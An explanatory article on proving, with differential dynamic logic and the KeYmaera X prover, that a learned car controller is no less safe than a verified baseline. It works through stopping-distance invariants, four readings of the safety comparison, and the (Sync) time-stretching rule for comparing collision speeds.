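# Certifying that a learned controller is no less safe than a verified baseline

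## What does it mean for a learned controller to be no less safe than a verified one?

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor, an aircraft, or a car together with the road users around it. Each command changes how the plant behaves, which changes the next measurement and therefore the next command. This arrangement is called a closed loop. In cruise control, for example, the controller reads the car's speed and sets the throttle.

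A computer-controlled car is a hybrid system, because the computer makes decisions in discrete steps while the car moves continuously. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives the example of a car that follows another and keeps accelerating slightly too long. Nothing has gone wrong yet at the moment of the bad decision. A little later, but still before the crash, the follower reaches a state from which no command within the limits of its engine and brakes can prevent one. Judging whether a command is safe therefore requires considering everything the system might do afterwards.

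A verified baseline is a controller, or a set of permitted control choices, that has been mathematically proved safe for a stated model of the plant. A learned controller is a control rule produced by training. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values, which maps sensor readings to commands.

Learned controllers replace proved ones mostly for better performance. A proof has to cover the worst case its model permits, such as the weakest brakes and the longest reaction time, so a controller designed with the proof in mind tends to keep large gaps and brake early. Training can tune behaviour to the most common situations, and a network can take inputs, such as camera images, for which nobody has a simple rule. But good average performance can hide bad decisions. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft,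 takes its advice from a numerically optimised policy. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, reports that a formal analysis of the system reduced half a trillion cases to one page of logic and found 15 billion counterexamples.

Testing alone cannot rule out such cases, because a car has infinitely many possible combinations of speed and distance and tests can check only finitely many. A proof can cover them all, but "no less safe than the baseline" has at least four readings, and a controller can satisfy one while failing another. Stating them precisely requires a language for hybrid systems and a verified baseline to compare against.

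### A logic for programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. It extends dynamic logic, which Vaughan Pratt devised in the 1970s for ordinary computer programs, by allowing differential equations as program statements. The user describes the controller and the plant as one program, built from seven constructs. In the table, x′ is the rate at which x changes over time.

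| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x at once to the value of the expression e |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to any real number whatever |
| ?Q | Continues if the condition Q is true; otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

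Several of these constructs leave the outcome open on purpose. For example, the model's writer may not know whether another driver will brake or accelerate, and α ∪ β allows for both. A run that fails a test ?Q is discarded, so a model whose tests discard every run satisfies every safety claim. A reader of a dL proof therefore has to check the program as well as the theorem.

The central formula, [α]φ, means that φ holds in every state the program α can reach. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that α can reach at least one state where φ holds. A typical safety theorem has the form ψ → [α]φ, which means that if ψ is true at the start, φ is true after every possible run. Platzer notes that a car that never moves satisfies such a theorem, so proving that the car can also get somewhere requires a formula with ⟨α⟩.

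A proof in dL breaks the program into smaller parts. To prove [α ∪ β]φ, one proves [α]φ and [β]φ separately. To prove [α; β]φ, one proves [α][β]φ, which means that β is safe after α has run. One removes an assignment by substituting the new value into the formula, and a test ?Q becomes the assumption that Q is true. Once no program constructs remain, the formula is a statement about real numbers with addition and multiplication. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm, called quantifier elimination, can decide every such statement.

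Loops and differential equations do not come apart so easily. For a loop α∗ one has to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step of the system can break. The proof then has three parts:

- the starting condition implies the invariant;
- if the invariant holds before one pass through α, it holds after that pass;
- the invariant implies the safety condition φ.

This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it covers any number of passes. A dL theorem about a car can therefore hold for a trip of any length, whereas tools that compute reachable states numerically usually work only up to a fixed time limit.

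For a differential equation, the obvious approach is to solve it and check the solution at every time t ≥ 0. That works for a car with constant acceleration. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, though, and even when one exists it may contain sines or exponentials, for which Tarski's procedure is no help. The alternative is to reason about the direction of change. Suppose the equations are x₁′ = f₁, …, xₙ′ = fₙ, and let p be some expression in these variables. The Lie derivative of p is its rate of change along the motion:

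Lp = (∂p/∂x₁)·f₁ + … + (∂p/∂xₙ)·fₙ

Computing Lp takes only differentiation and substitution. By the differential invariant rule, p ≥ 0 holds throughout the motion if p ≥ 0 at the start and Lp ≥ 0 wherever the domain condition Q holds. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) gives a very simple example, in which x starts at 1 and x′ = 2. Here x ≥ 0 forever, because x starts nonnegative and its derivative is never negative. A less trivial case is rotation, x′ = y and y′ = −x. The solutions are trigonometric, but the proof doesn't need them. The Lie derivative of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the distance from the origin never changes.

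Platzer shows that it is unsound to check the derivative only where p ≥ 0 on the grounds that the system has not left that region yet. One counterexample is x′ = 1 and y′ = y, with p = −(x − y)². Here p ≥ 0 only where x = y, and the Lie derivative of p is zero there. The check would therefore "prove" that x and y stay equal, although x grows linearly and y grows exponentially.

### Stopping before a wall

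Consider a car at position x with speed v ≥ 0, heading for a wall at position m. At each decision it may either brake with deceleration b, or accelerate at rate A provided that a condition χ holds. At most ε seconds pass before it decides again. Platzer treats this case with a stoplight in place of the wall. As a program, the closed loop is:

(((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗

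The variable t is a clock that limits each stretch of driving to ε seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 keeps the brakes from pushing the car backwards. The theorem to prove is that, for b > 0 and A ≥ 0, if v² ≤ 2b(m − x) at the start, then x ≤ m after every run.

Let p = 2b(m − x) − v², and take p ≥ 0 as the loop invariant. It holds at the start because the starting condition is p ≥ 0 rearranged. It also implies 2b(m − x) ≥ v² ≥ 0, which gives x ≤ m because b is positive. The third and last part of the loop proof is to show that one pass preserves the invariant, whichever choice the controller makes.

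If the car brakes, then x′ = v and v′ = −b. The Lie derivative of p is

(−2b)·v + (−2v)·(−b) = 0.

So p stays constant while the car brakes, and if it was nonnegative before, it still is.

If the car accelerates, the Lie derivative is −2(A + b)v, which is zero or negative. The differential invariant rule does not apply, and rightly so, since accelerating towards a wall uses up the margin. Here the solution is simple enough to use directly. After t seconds p has fallen by (A + b)(At² + 2vt), and this loss is largest at t = ε. The invariant survives exactly when the margin can absorb that loss, which gives the condition for acceleration:

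χ: 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

With χ chosen this way, both branches preserve p ≥ 0, which completes the proof. For example, at 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s², the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, χ permits acceleration only when the wall is more than 36 m away.

The starting condition is also as weak as possible. A car braking at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so if v² > 2b(m − x), a car that cannot brake harder than b will hit the wall. The theorem therefore covers exactly the starting states from which this car can stop in time.

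The program above leaves open whether the car brakes or accelerates when χ holds, so one proof covers a family of controllers. Such a description is called a control envelope, and it is one way to extend a proof to a learned controller.

### KeYmaera X and what it checks

Longer proofs of this kind are prone to errors. For instance, the printed version of χ in Platzer's 2012 survey has x − m where it should have m − x. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, is designed to catch such errors. Users can build proofs step by step or leave the search to automated scripts, and either way a small core checks every step against the axioms. According to Platzer's 2025 survey, the core has only a few thousand lines of code, and researchers have checked the soundness of the underlying calculus in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Users still have to trust the core's source code and the arithmetic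 solvers it calls, Mathematica or Z3. Besides ACAS X, people have used the prover for robots that avoid obstacles and for train control under the US Federal Railroad Administration's physics model, which includes slopes, curves and air brakes whose force builds slowly.

Because the core checks everything, nobody needs to trust whatever found the proof. Recent work relies heavily on this. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) uses an external, untrusted program that turns a certificate into a dL proof for KeYmaera X to check. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) adds axioms to the core for relating one program to another, but keeps its automated proof scripts outside the core.

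Language models can now do part of the searching for proofs as well. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5, a model since superseded, propose proof scripts, run them in KeYmaera X and summarise what went wrong before trying again. Their five test problems included a train with air brakes and the coolant system of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 solved all five within a budget of eight runs and $24 per problem, while the prover's existing automation solved none. GPT-5 solved only two when it received the full list of its past attempts instead of a summary. One of the five had taken a human expert three days. The labour of proving has long been the main objection to this style of verification, and that objection is weakening. However, no prover can check whether the right model of the physical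 system was chosen.

### The proof holds for the model

The theorem about the wall assumes a flat road, exact sensors, brakes that deliver b from the instant of the command, and a controller that never takes longer than ε. On a wet road, the same car's brakes might deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 6. Starting 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the car meets the theorem's condition for b = 6 but hits the wall at √(400 − 8·34) = √128, or 11.3 m/s. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover a road where the brakes deliver less than b.

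Such mismatches can arise even without a physical car. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied neural network controllers for highway driving, a shared case study set by the formal-methods conference ABZ. They proved in dL that a car on a single lane never collides with the car ahead or behind, for a trip of any length, with reaction times and braking forces that may vary within bounds. However, the simulator that the organisers supplied for training the networks disagreed with their written specification, and a network trained under different physics learns behaviour suited to those physics. Prebet and colleagues tried to repair the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples in the trained networks' behaviour. They call this a model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the gap between simulation and reality.

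The remedy is to check separately how well the model fits the system. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for Autoware, an open-source software platform for self-driving cars. The real path-following code was too complex to verify directly, so Ishii proved that an abstract version keeps the car close to its planned path, then used simulator recordings to check how well the real software met the constraints the proof relies on. In those runs, the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. A speed error of 0.8 m/s matters for braking, because a car decelerating at 6 m/s² needs 2.7 m more to stop from 20.8 m/s than from 20 m/s.

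When two controllers are compared, the model must also use the same plant for both. If it gives the learned controller better tyres than the baseline, any difference in measured safety could be due to the tyres.

### Braking late but harder

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the wall is 30 m away. The road and tyres allow braking of up to 8 m/s², but the baseline was designed cautiously and brakes at 6 m/s², starting immediately. Since 20² = 400 is more than 2·6·30 = 360, the theorem's starting condition is false and the baseline cannot avoid a crash. The quantity p from the proof gives the impact speed. It equals 360 − 400 = −40 at the start and stays constant during braking. At the wall, m − x is zero, so −v² = −40 and the car hits at √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s.

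Suppose a learned controller brakes at 8 m/s² but starts half a second later than the baseline. The car travels 10 m at full speed before braking, which leaves 20 m for braking. It hits the wall at √(400 − 2·8·20) = √80 = 8.9 m/s, with twice the kinetic energy of the baseline's crash. If the delay is only 0.25 s, the car has 25 m left, and since 400 − 2·8·25 = 0, it stops just as it reaches the wall. The two controllers hit the wall at the same speed when 400 − 16(30 − 20d) = 40, which gives a delay d of 0.375 s.

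The same algebra works for any start. For a car at speed v and distance D from the wall, with braking rates b for the baseline and a larger b′ for the learned controller, the break-even delay is

d = (D/v)·(1 − b/b′)

as long as the baseline would hit the wall. Here that is 1.5 s × 0.25 = 0.375 s. The formula has an uncomfortable consequence. The closer the wall, the shorter the break-even delay, and it shrinks towards zero. A controller with any fixed delay, however small, does worse than the baseline from some starting states, no matter how hard it brakes afterwards. At 20 m/s the controller with a 0.25 s delay loses whenever the wall is less than 20 m away.

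The theorem cannot rank these crashes, because x ≤ m is false in both, but they can be ranked by collision speed. Kolčák and colleagues studied collision speed because case studies from an industry partner required proofs that, for example, a car hits an obstacle more slowly if its emergency brake comes on sooner. They extended dL to compare two motions in this way. Collision speed leaves out a good deal, such as the angle of impact or who is in the way, but it replaces a yes-or-no property with a quantity that can be compared between two controllers.

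### Four readings of "no less safe"

Let s be a starting state and J(s) the outcome from s, with lower values better. In the running example, s is a speed and a distance to the wall, and J(s) is the collision speed, or zero if the car stops in time. J_B is the outcome under the baseline, and J_L is the outcome under the learned controller. If the plant can behave in several ways from the same start, because another driver may or may not brake, J(s) is the worst possible outcome. This matches the formula [α]φ, which covers all runs. Let S be the set of starting states under consideration.

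| Reading | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Inherited safety | From every start that the baseline's proof covers, every run of the learned controller satisfies the same proved property |
| State-by-state comparison | J_L(s) ≤ J_B(s) for every s in S |
| Worst-case comparison | The largest value of J_L on S is at most the largest value of J_B on S |
| Average comparison | The mean of J_L is at most the mean of J_B, for a given probability distribution over S |

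The state-by-state claim is the strong one. It implies the worst-case claim because J_L(s) ≤ J_B(s) ≤ the largest value of J_B for every s in S. When S is infinite and J_B has no largest value, the least upper bound takes its place. The state-by-state claim also implies the average claim, because averaging preserves inequalities whatever the weights. Finally, it implies inherited safety when the proved property is the absence of a collision and S includes all the starting states that the proof covers. From those states J_B is zero, so J_L, which cannot be negative, must be zero too.

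None of these implications runs backwards. The controller that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.25 s delay is enough to show it for the worst-case and average claims, with three starting states:

| Starting state | Baseline's collision speed | Learned controller's collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall | 6.3 m/s | 0 |
| 20 m/s, 10 m from the wall | 16.7 m/s | 17.9 m/s |
| 6 m/s, 3.2 m from the wall | 0 | 3.0 m/s |

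Let S consist of two equally likely starts, the one at 30 m and the slow one at 3.2 m. The learned controller does better than the baseline on both worst-case collision speed (3.0 m/s against 6.3 m/s) and average collision speed (1.5 m/s against 3.2 m/s). But from the slow start it hits the wall and the baseline does not, so the state-by-state claim and inherited safety both fail.

The worst-case and average claims are also independent: neither implies the other. If S contains the starts at 30 m and 10 m with equal weight, the learned controller does better on average, 8.9 m/s against 11.5 m/s, but has the worse worst case. In the earlier pair with the slow start, if nine starts out of ten are slow, the learned controller keeps its better worst case but has the worse average, 2.7 m/s against the baseline's 0.6 m/s. Because the averages depend on how often each situation occurs, a developer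 who reports one has to say where the distribution came from, and the result may not carry over to a city with different traffic. An average comparison that held for every possible distribution would be as strong as the state-by-state claim, since for any single state, one of those distributions puts all its weight on that state.

Inherited safety doesn't imply the rest because the proof covers only states from which the car can still stop. A controller that copies the baseline in those states and does nothing otherwise inherits the whole proof. But if the car starts at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, this controller hits the wall at 20 m/s, while the baseline would have slowed to 6.3 m/s.

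If S contains only starts that the baseline's proof covers, most of these distinctions vanish. The baseline's outcome is then zero everywhere, so a learned controller can match its worst case only by never crashing either. To match its average, the learned controller can crash only with probability zero. The readings differ where the baseline itself can crash, such as when a child runs into the road inside the stopping distance or a lorry sheds its load. S should include such states even though the proof doesn't cover them, because they are the ones in which people get hurt.

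A certifier's choice among these readings depends partly on values. An average allows many small improvements to offset a serious harm to somebody else. A worst-case comparison ignores everything below the maximum, so a controller could make every minor collision worse and still pass. The state-by-state claim allows neither, so it is the most natural meaning of "the change makes nothing worse", but it is also the hardest to satisfy. The late-but-harder controller cannot meet it on the full range of starts, so its developer would have to remove the delay or limit the claim to the region where it holds. At 20 m/s with a 0.25 s delay, that region begins 20 m from the wall.

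## How can two collision speeds be compared without solving the equations of motion?

Comparing collision speeds state by state involves two runs, one under each controller, but the dL formula [α]φ describes the runs of a single program. Kolčák and colleagues found a way to express both runs in one formula and prove it without solving any differential equations. Their work grew out of discussions with Mazda staff, and it starts with an example in which two cars stand at rest, 1 m from a wall. Car 1 accelerates towards the wall at 1 m/s² and car 2 at 2 m/s², and the question is which car hits the wall faster.

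The equations for these two cars are easy to solve by hand. After t seconds, car 1 has speed t and has covered t²/2 metres, so it reaches the wall at t = √2 with a speed of √2 ≈ 1.41 m/s. Car 2 has speed 2t and has covered t² metres, so it reaches the wall at t = 1 with a speed of 2 m/s. It is harder to find an argument that still works when nobody can write down the solutions.

### Why equal times are the wrong times

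Proving that v₁ ≤ v₂ at every moment on a shared clock doesn't show which car hits the wall faster, because the cars hit it at different times. The inequality holds here, since t ≤ 2t. But when car 2 hits the wall at t = 1 s, car 1 is only halfway there, moving at 1 m/s. Car 1 gains speed for another 0.41 s before it arrives, and the inequality at t = 1 s doesn't limit how fast it is going by then.

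In this example, the order of the speeds at equal times happens to match the order of the collision speeds. With brakes, the two orders can be opposite. Suppose the baseline car starts at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², while a second car starts from the same state but brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 s. The delayed car hits the wall after 2.03 s at √48 = 6.9 m/s. At that moment the baseline car is still 1.7 m from the wall and moving at 7.8 m/s, so the delayed car looks better when speeds are compared at equal times. But the baseline car keeps braking over the last 1.7 m and hits the wall at 6.3 m/s, so the delayed car has the worse crash.

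Collision speeds therefore have to be compared at equal positions, and the two cars reach equal positions at different times.

### Two programs that share no variables

dL needs no new syntax to describe a pair of cars. Give each car its own variables, and write δ₁ for the motion x₁′ = v₁, v₁′ = 1 and δ₂ for the motion x₂′ = v₂, v₂′ = 2. The claim is then

Γ → [δ₁; δ₂](x₁ = x₂ = 1 → v₁ ≤ v₂)

where Γ is the starting condition that all four variables are zero. The condition x₁ = x₂ = 1 is the exit condition, which picks out the moments to compare.

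The program δ₁; δ₂ runs car 1 and then car 2, but it can still model the cars moving in parallel because, as Kolčák and colleagues prove, the order makes no difference. A program doesn't change any variable that doesn't occur in it, so δ₁ changes only car 1's half of the state and δ₂ only car 2's half. The combined program therefore reaches a pair of states exactly when δ₁ can reach the first and δ₂ can reach the second. Each motion can last any length of time, independently of the other, so the reachable pairs include the one needed here, with car 1 after √2 seconds and car 2 after one second.

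To compare two controllers, we treat the two cars as two possible histories of the same car. Γ can require both histories to start with the same speed, distance to the wall and brakes, which keeps the plant the same in both. A theorem with such a Γ compares the controllers state by state, for every starting state that Γ allows.

Unpredictable events are harder to match. If another driver may or may not brake, the formula pairs every behaviour of that driver in one history with every behaviour in the other, so it compares the learned controller's worst outcome with the baseline's best. This is stricter than the state-by-state reading, which compares the two controllers' worst cases.

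For the two accelerating cars, KeYmaera X can prove the formula by solving both motions. What remains is a statement about real numbers:

for all t₁ ≥ 0 and t₂ ≥ 0, if t₁²/2 = 1 and t₂² = 1, then t₁ ≤ 2t₂.

Quantifier elimination proves the statement. (The 2020 paper misprints the last term as t₂, which would make the statement false, since √2 is greater than 1.) But this method works only if we have solutions to the differential equations and can express them in dL. The usual alternative, the differential invariant rule, doesn't apply to the formula as it stands, because the rule requires one set of differential equations followed by a plain condition, and here a second set of equations follows the first.

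### Stretching time

We can compare the speeds by merging the two motions into one, with car 2's clock running at a variable rate so that the cars are always at the same position. Kolčák and colleagues call the function that relates the clocks a time stretch function. It is a function k on an interval [0, T] with k(0) = 0, a continuous derivative, and k′(t) > 0 throughout. When car 1's clock shows t, car 2's clock shows k(t). Because k′ is positive, car 2's clock never stops or runs backwards.

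Stretching time changes a differential equation in a simple way. If ψ solves x′ = f(x), let ρ(t) = ψ(k(t)). By the chain rule,

ρ′(t) = k′(t)·ψ′(k(t)) = k′(t)·f(ρ(t)).

So the stretched motion obeys the old equation with its right-hand side multiplied by k′(t), and it passes through the same states in the same order, but at different times. As Kolčák and colleagues explain in a 2019 talk, stretching time loses the time at which a car reaches position x but keeps its speed v there. For a collision with a fixed wall, only the car's speed at the wall matters.

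In the example, the cars are at the same position when t²/2 = k(t)², so k(t) = t/√2, and car 2's clock runs at about 71% of the rate of car 1's. Car 2's stretched equations are x₂′ = v₂/√2 and v₂′ = √2, which give v₂ = √2·t, while v₁ = t. Car 2 is therefore faster by a factor of √2 at every position, and at the wall, where t = √2, the speeds are √2 and 2 as before. v₂ is still car 2's true speed in metres per second, but it is no longer the rate at which x₂ changes on the new clock.

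### Synchronizers, or how to avoid writing k

To find k in this example, we had to solve the equations of motion, which is what we were trying to avoid. dL also often cannot express k. For example, k contains a square root if the two cars start with some speed, and Kolčák and colleagues give a pair of motions, one with drag and one at constant speed, for which k(t) = log(1 + t).

The merged equations contain only the derivative k′, which dL can express. An expression g₁ in car 1's variables and an expression g₂ in car 2's variables form a synchronizer if g₁ = g₂ at the start and each strictly increases along its own car's motion. For collisions with a wall, the natural choice is position, g₁ = x₁ and g₂ = x₂.

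Write G₁(t) for the value of g₁ after car 1 has moved for t seconds, and G₂(t) likewise for car 2. Since G₂ strictly increases, it has an inverse, and

k(t) = G₂⁻¹(G₁(t))

is the time on car 2's clock at which g₂ equals the current value of g₁. Differentiating gives

k′(t) = G₁′(t) / G₂′(k(t)).

The numerator is the Lie derivative of g₁ along car 1's motion, L₁g₁, and the denominator is the Lie derivative of g₂ along car 2's motion, L₂g₂. Computing them doesn't require k, G₁ or G₂.

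If car 1 obeys z₁′ = f₁(z₁) with domain Q₁, and car 2 obeys z₂′ = f₂(z₂) with domain Q₂, where z₁ and z₂ stand for all of each car's variables, the synchronized dynamics are

z₁′ = f₁(z₁), z₂′ = (L₁g₁ / L₂g₂)·f₂(z₂) & Q₁ ∧ Q₂ ∧ L₁g₁ > 0 ∧ L₂g₂ > 0.

This is a single system of differential equations with one time variable. It keeps g₁ and g₂ equal because g₂ now changes at the rate (L₁g₁ / L₂g₂)·L₂g₂ = L₁g₁, the same rate as g₁.

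For two cars with accelerations a₁ and a₂, synchronized by position, L₁x₁ = v₁ and L₂x₂ = v₂. The ratio is v₁/v₂, and the equations become

x₁′ = v₁, v₁′ = a₁, x₂′ = v₁, v₂′ = a₂·v₁/v₂.

Both positions now advance together at the rate v₁, so position has in effect replaced time as the independent variable. An acceleration of a₂ adds a₂/v₂ to the speed v₂ per metre travelled, and multiplying by v₁, the number of metres travelled per second, gives the last equation.

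### The premises of the (Sync) rule

Kolčák and colleagues turned this construction into a proof rule they call (Sync). The rule has five premises and the conclusion Γ → [δ₁; δ₂](E → φ), where E is the exit condition and φ is the comparison to prove.

| Premise | Meaning for two cars and a wall |
|---|---|
| Γ → g₁ = g₂ | The cars start level |
| Γ → [δ₁] L₁g₁ > 0 | Car 1 always moves forwards |
| Γ → [δ₂] L₂g₂ > 0 | Car 2 always moves forwards |
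| E → g₁ = g₂ | If both cars are at the wall, they are level |
| Γ → [δ₁ ⊗ δ₂](E → φ) | In the synchronized dynamics, written δ₁ ⊗ δ₂, the comparison holds whenever both cars are at the wall |

The last premise is normally the hard one. The other four look like formalities, but leaving any of them out would let false theorems through:

- Suppose car 1 started 5 m ahead. The synchronized dynamics would preserve the 5 m gap for ever, the cars would never both be at the wall, and the last premise would hold whatever φ was.
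- A car that slowed to a stop and then set off again could still hit the wall. But the synchronized dynamics end as soon as a speed reaches zero, so the proof would never look at that collision.
- If the exit condition allowed car 1 to hit a wall at 1 m and car 2 a different wall at 2 m, the synchronized dynamics would never reach the pair of states in question, because they keep the cars level.

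### Why the rule is sound

The soundness proof has to show that the synchronized dynamics miss no pair of states that matters. Suppose car 1 has moved for t₁ seconds and car 2 for t₂ seconds, and the resulting pair satisfies E. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since E implies g₁ = g₂, we have G₁(t₁) = G₂(t₂).
2. G₁ and G₂ start at the same value and strictly increase, so k = G₂⁻¹∘G₁ is a time stretch function on [0, t₁], and k(t₁) = t₂.
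3. By the chain rule, running car 1 to time t and car 2 to time k(t) solves the synchronized equations. The domain conditions hold throughout, because each car satisfied its own domain and both rates are positive.
4. At t = t₁ the synchronized dynamics therefore reach exactly the pair we started with, and the last premise guarantees φ there.

Conversely, every synchronized run comes from a real pair of runs, one for each car, because the difference g₁ − g₂ has derivative zero along it and undoing the time stretch recovers each car's run. If the first four premises hold and the last one fails, the original claim is therefore false, so applying the rule never loses information needed to prove a true claim. The 2019 preprint also has a more general rule based on simulation relations, but the user has to find the relation.

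Kolčák and colleagues extended KeYmaera X with a program that applies (Sync) by taking the conclusion and generating the premises as new goals. A proof that uses (Sync) depends on that program and on the pen-and-paper argument above, as well as on the prover's small core. Kolčák and colleagues have published the extended prover and their worked examples, so others can rerun the proofs.

### Constant acceleration, and where the invariant comes from

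In their first case study, Kolčák and colleagues compare two cars with constant accelerations. Let 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂, let both cars start at position 0, and let their initial speeds satisfy 0 < u₁ ≤ u₂. The claim is that v₁ ≤ v₂ when both cars have travelled the same distance. (The 2020 paper doesn't state that the slower car's initial speed must be positive, but the rule requires it.)

Synchronizing by position gives the equations above. The differential invariant rule cannot finish the proof directly, because it requires that v₂ − v₁ never decrease, and this difference sometimes does. Its rate of change is a₂·v₁/v₂ − a₁, which is negative if car 2 is much faster, because a fast car spends less time on each metre and gains less speed there. For example, let car 1 start at 1 m/s with acceleration 1 m/s², and car 2 at 10 m/s with acceleration 2 m/s². The gap between their speeds shrinks from 9 m/s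 at the start to 7.2 m/s after 10 m, but it never reaches zero.

Kolčák and colleagues used this invariant instead:

a₂(v₁² − u₁²) = a₁(v₂² − u₂²)

Both sides are zero at the start. On the synchronized clock, the left side changes at rate a₂·2v₁·a₁ and the right side at the equal rate a₁·2v₂·(a₂v₁/v₂). They found the invariant by searching polynomials of degree two, and wrote in 2020 that they had no intuitive explanation for it.

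There is a simple one, and Kolčák and colleagues had already presented it in the 2019 talk, given by their co-author Jérémy Dubut. A car with constant acceleration a and initial speed u satisfies v² − u² = 2ax. Multiplied by half the mass, this equation says that the kinetic energy gained equals force times distance. At the same position x, the two cars satisfy

(v₁² − u₁²)/(2a₁) = x = (v₂² − u₂²)/(2a₂)

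and cross-multiplying gives the invariant. It expresses the fact that over equal distances the cars gain kinetic energy, per kilogram, in the ratio of their accelerations.

If a₂ > 0, the invariant gives v₁² − u₁² = (a₁/a₂)(v₂² − u₂²). The fraction is at most 1 and car 2 never drops below its initial speed, so v₁² − u₁² ≤ v₂² − u₂². Since u₁ ≤ u₂, the claim v₁ ≤ v₂ follows. This argument still works if only a₁ is zero. The starting condition also allows both accelerations to be zero. In that case the invariant reduces to 0 = 0, but neither speed changes, so v₁ = u₁ ≤ u₂ = v₂.

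The energy equation also shows that constant acceleration doesn't need (Sync) at all. For a single car, the Lie derivative of v² − 2ax is 2va − 2av = 0, so v² = u² + 2ax is an ordinary differential invariant. Proving it separately for each car and setting both positions to l gives

v₁² = u₁² + 2a₁l ≤ u₂² + 2a₂l = v₂².

This covers zero acceleration and cars that start from rest, including the original example, where it gives squared speeds of 2 and 4. The case study therefore demonstrates the rule more than it shows that the rule is needed.

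The 2019 preprint gave a different proof of a slightly narrower version, with equal initial speeds and a₁ < a₂. To prove that a quantity p stays nonnegative, it is unsound in general to check its derivative only where p ≥ 0, but Kolčák and colleagues show that this check is sound if the Lie derivative is strictly positive there. At the first moment when p could turn negative, it would be zero and rising, so it cannot turn negative. With p = v₂ − v₁, the proof can therefore assume v₁ ≤ v₂ while establishing a₁v₂ < a₂v₁, which is the condition for the gap to grow.

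### Two kinds of drag

Drag is a better test because KeYmaera X cannot simply solve both motions, whose solutions contain exponentials and logarithms. Consider two objects that coast towards a wall. Object 1 experiences quadratic drag, v₁′ = −v₁², as in turbulent flow. Object 2 experiences linear drag, v₂′ = −v₂, as in a thick, slow-moving fluid. All constants are set to 1, so the numbers have no units. Both objects start at position 0, with initial speeds 0 < v₂ ≤ v₁ ≤ 1. The claim is that object 1 is at least as fast as object 2 at every position they both reach.

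The rule first requires a proof that both speeds stay positive. The differential invariant rule doesn't help because both speeds are decreasing. Kolčák and colleagues instead use a related rule for quantities that decrease at a rate of at most a bounded multiple of their current value. Such a quantity can approach zero but never reach it.

Synchronizing by position multiplies object 2's equations by v₁/v₂. Its speed now obeys v₂′ = −v₂·(v₁/v₂) = −v₁, and the difference v₁ − v₂ changes at the rate

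−v₁² + v₁ = v₁(1 − v₁).

This is nonnegative as long as v₁ ≤ 1, which is true at the start and remains true because v₁ only decreases. The differential invariant rule then completes the proof without using exponentials.

A hand calculation agrees with the theorem. Dividing each deceleration by the speed gives the change in speed per unit of distance, which is −1 for linear drag and −v₁ for quadratic drag. An object with initial speed u therefore has speed u − x at position x under linear drag and u·e⁻ˣ under quadratic drag. Starting from speed 1, the speeds at x = 0.5 are 0.5 for linear drag and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for quadratic drag. The objects reach x = 0.5 at different times, after 0.69 time units for linear drag and 0.65 for quadratic drag.

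These formulas also show why this case calls for the rule. The linear object has a simple invariant, v₂ + x₂, but the corresponding invariant for the quadratic object is v₁ multiplied by an exponential of x₁, which dL cannot express. Tracking a conserved quantity for each object separately therefore doesn't work here, but the synchronized comparison does.

The assumption that speeds start at or below 1 is essential. In the 2019 preprint, Kolčák and colleagues study the same two laws from equal initial speeds above 1. There quadratic drag is the stronger of the two at first, and the order reverses. They prove that the quadratic object is no faster than the linear one, or else has already slowed to 1 or below. The exception is necessary, as the last row shows:

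| Initial speed | Position of wall | Impact speed, linear drag | Impact speed, quadratic drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If both objects start at speed 2, their speeds are equal again at a position of about 1.59, and beyond it the quadratic object is faster. Neither law gives the milder collision from every starting state, so we have to specify the region where any comparison holds. If both objects start at speed 1 and the wall is at distance 1 or more, the linear object never reaches it, and the theorem is true only because there is no pair of collisions to compare.

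### An engine that changes mode

The third case study compares a detailed model of a car with a simplified one. In the detailed model, car 1 accelerates at a until it reaches a speed v_cut, then at a lower rate a_cut. In the simplified model, car 2 accelerates at a throughout. Both cars start at the same speed. The aim is to show that car 2 is at least as fast as car 1 at every position, so that any upper limit proved for car 2's collision speed also holds for car 1.

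The proof synchronizes the two motions in two pieces. Until car 1 changes mode, the motions are identical, so the speeds are equal. Car 1 then starts the second piece at the same position as car 2, no faster and with lower acceleration, which is the constant-acceleration case again. For example, let both cars start at 10 m/s, with a = 3 m/s², a_cut = 1 m/s² and v_cut = 20 m/s. Car 1 reaches v_cut after 50 m. If the wall is 100 m from the start, car 1 hits it at √(400 + 2·1·50) = 22.4 m/s and car 2 at √(100 + 2·3·100) = 26.5 m/s.

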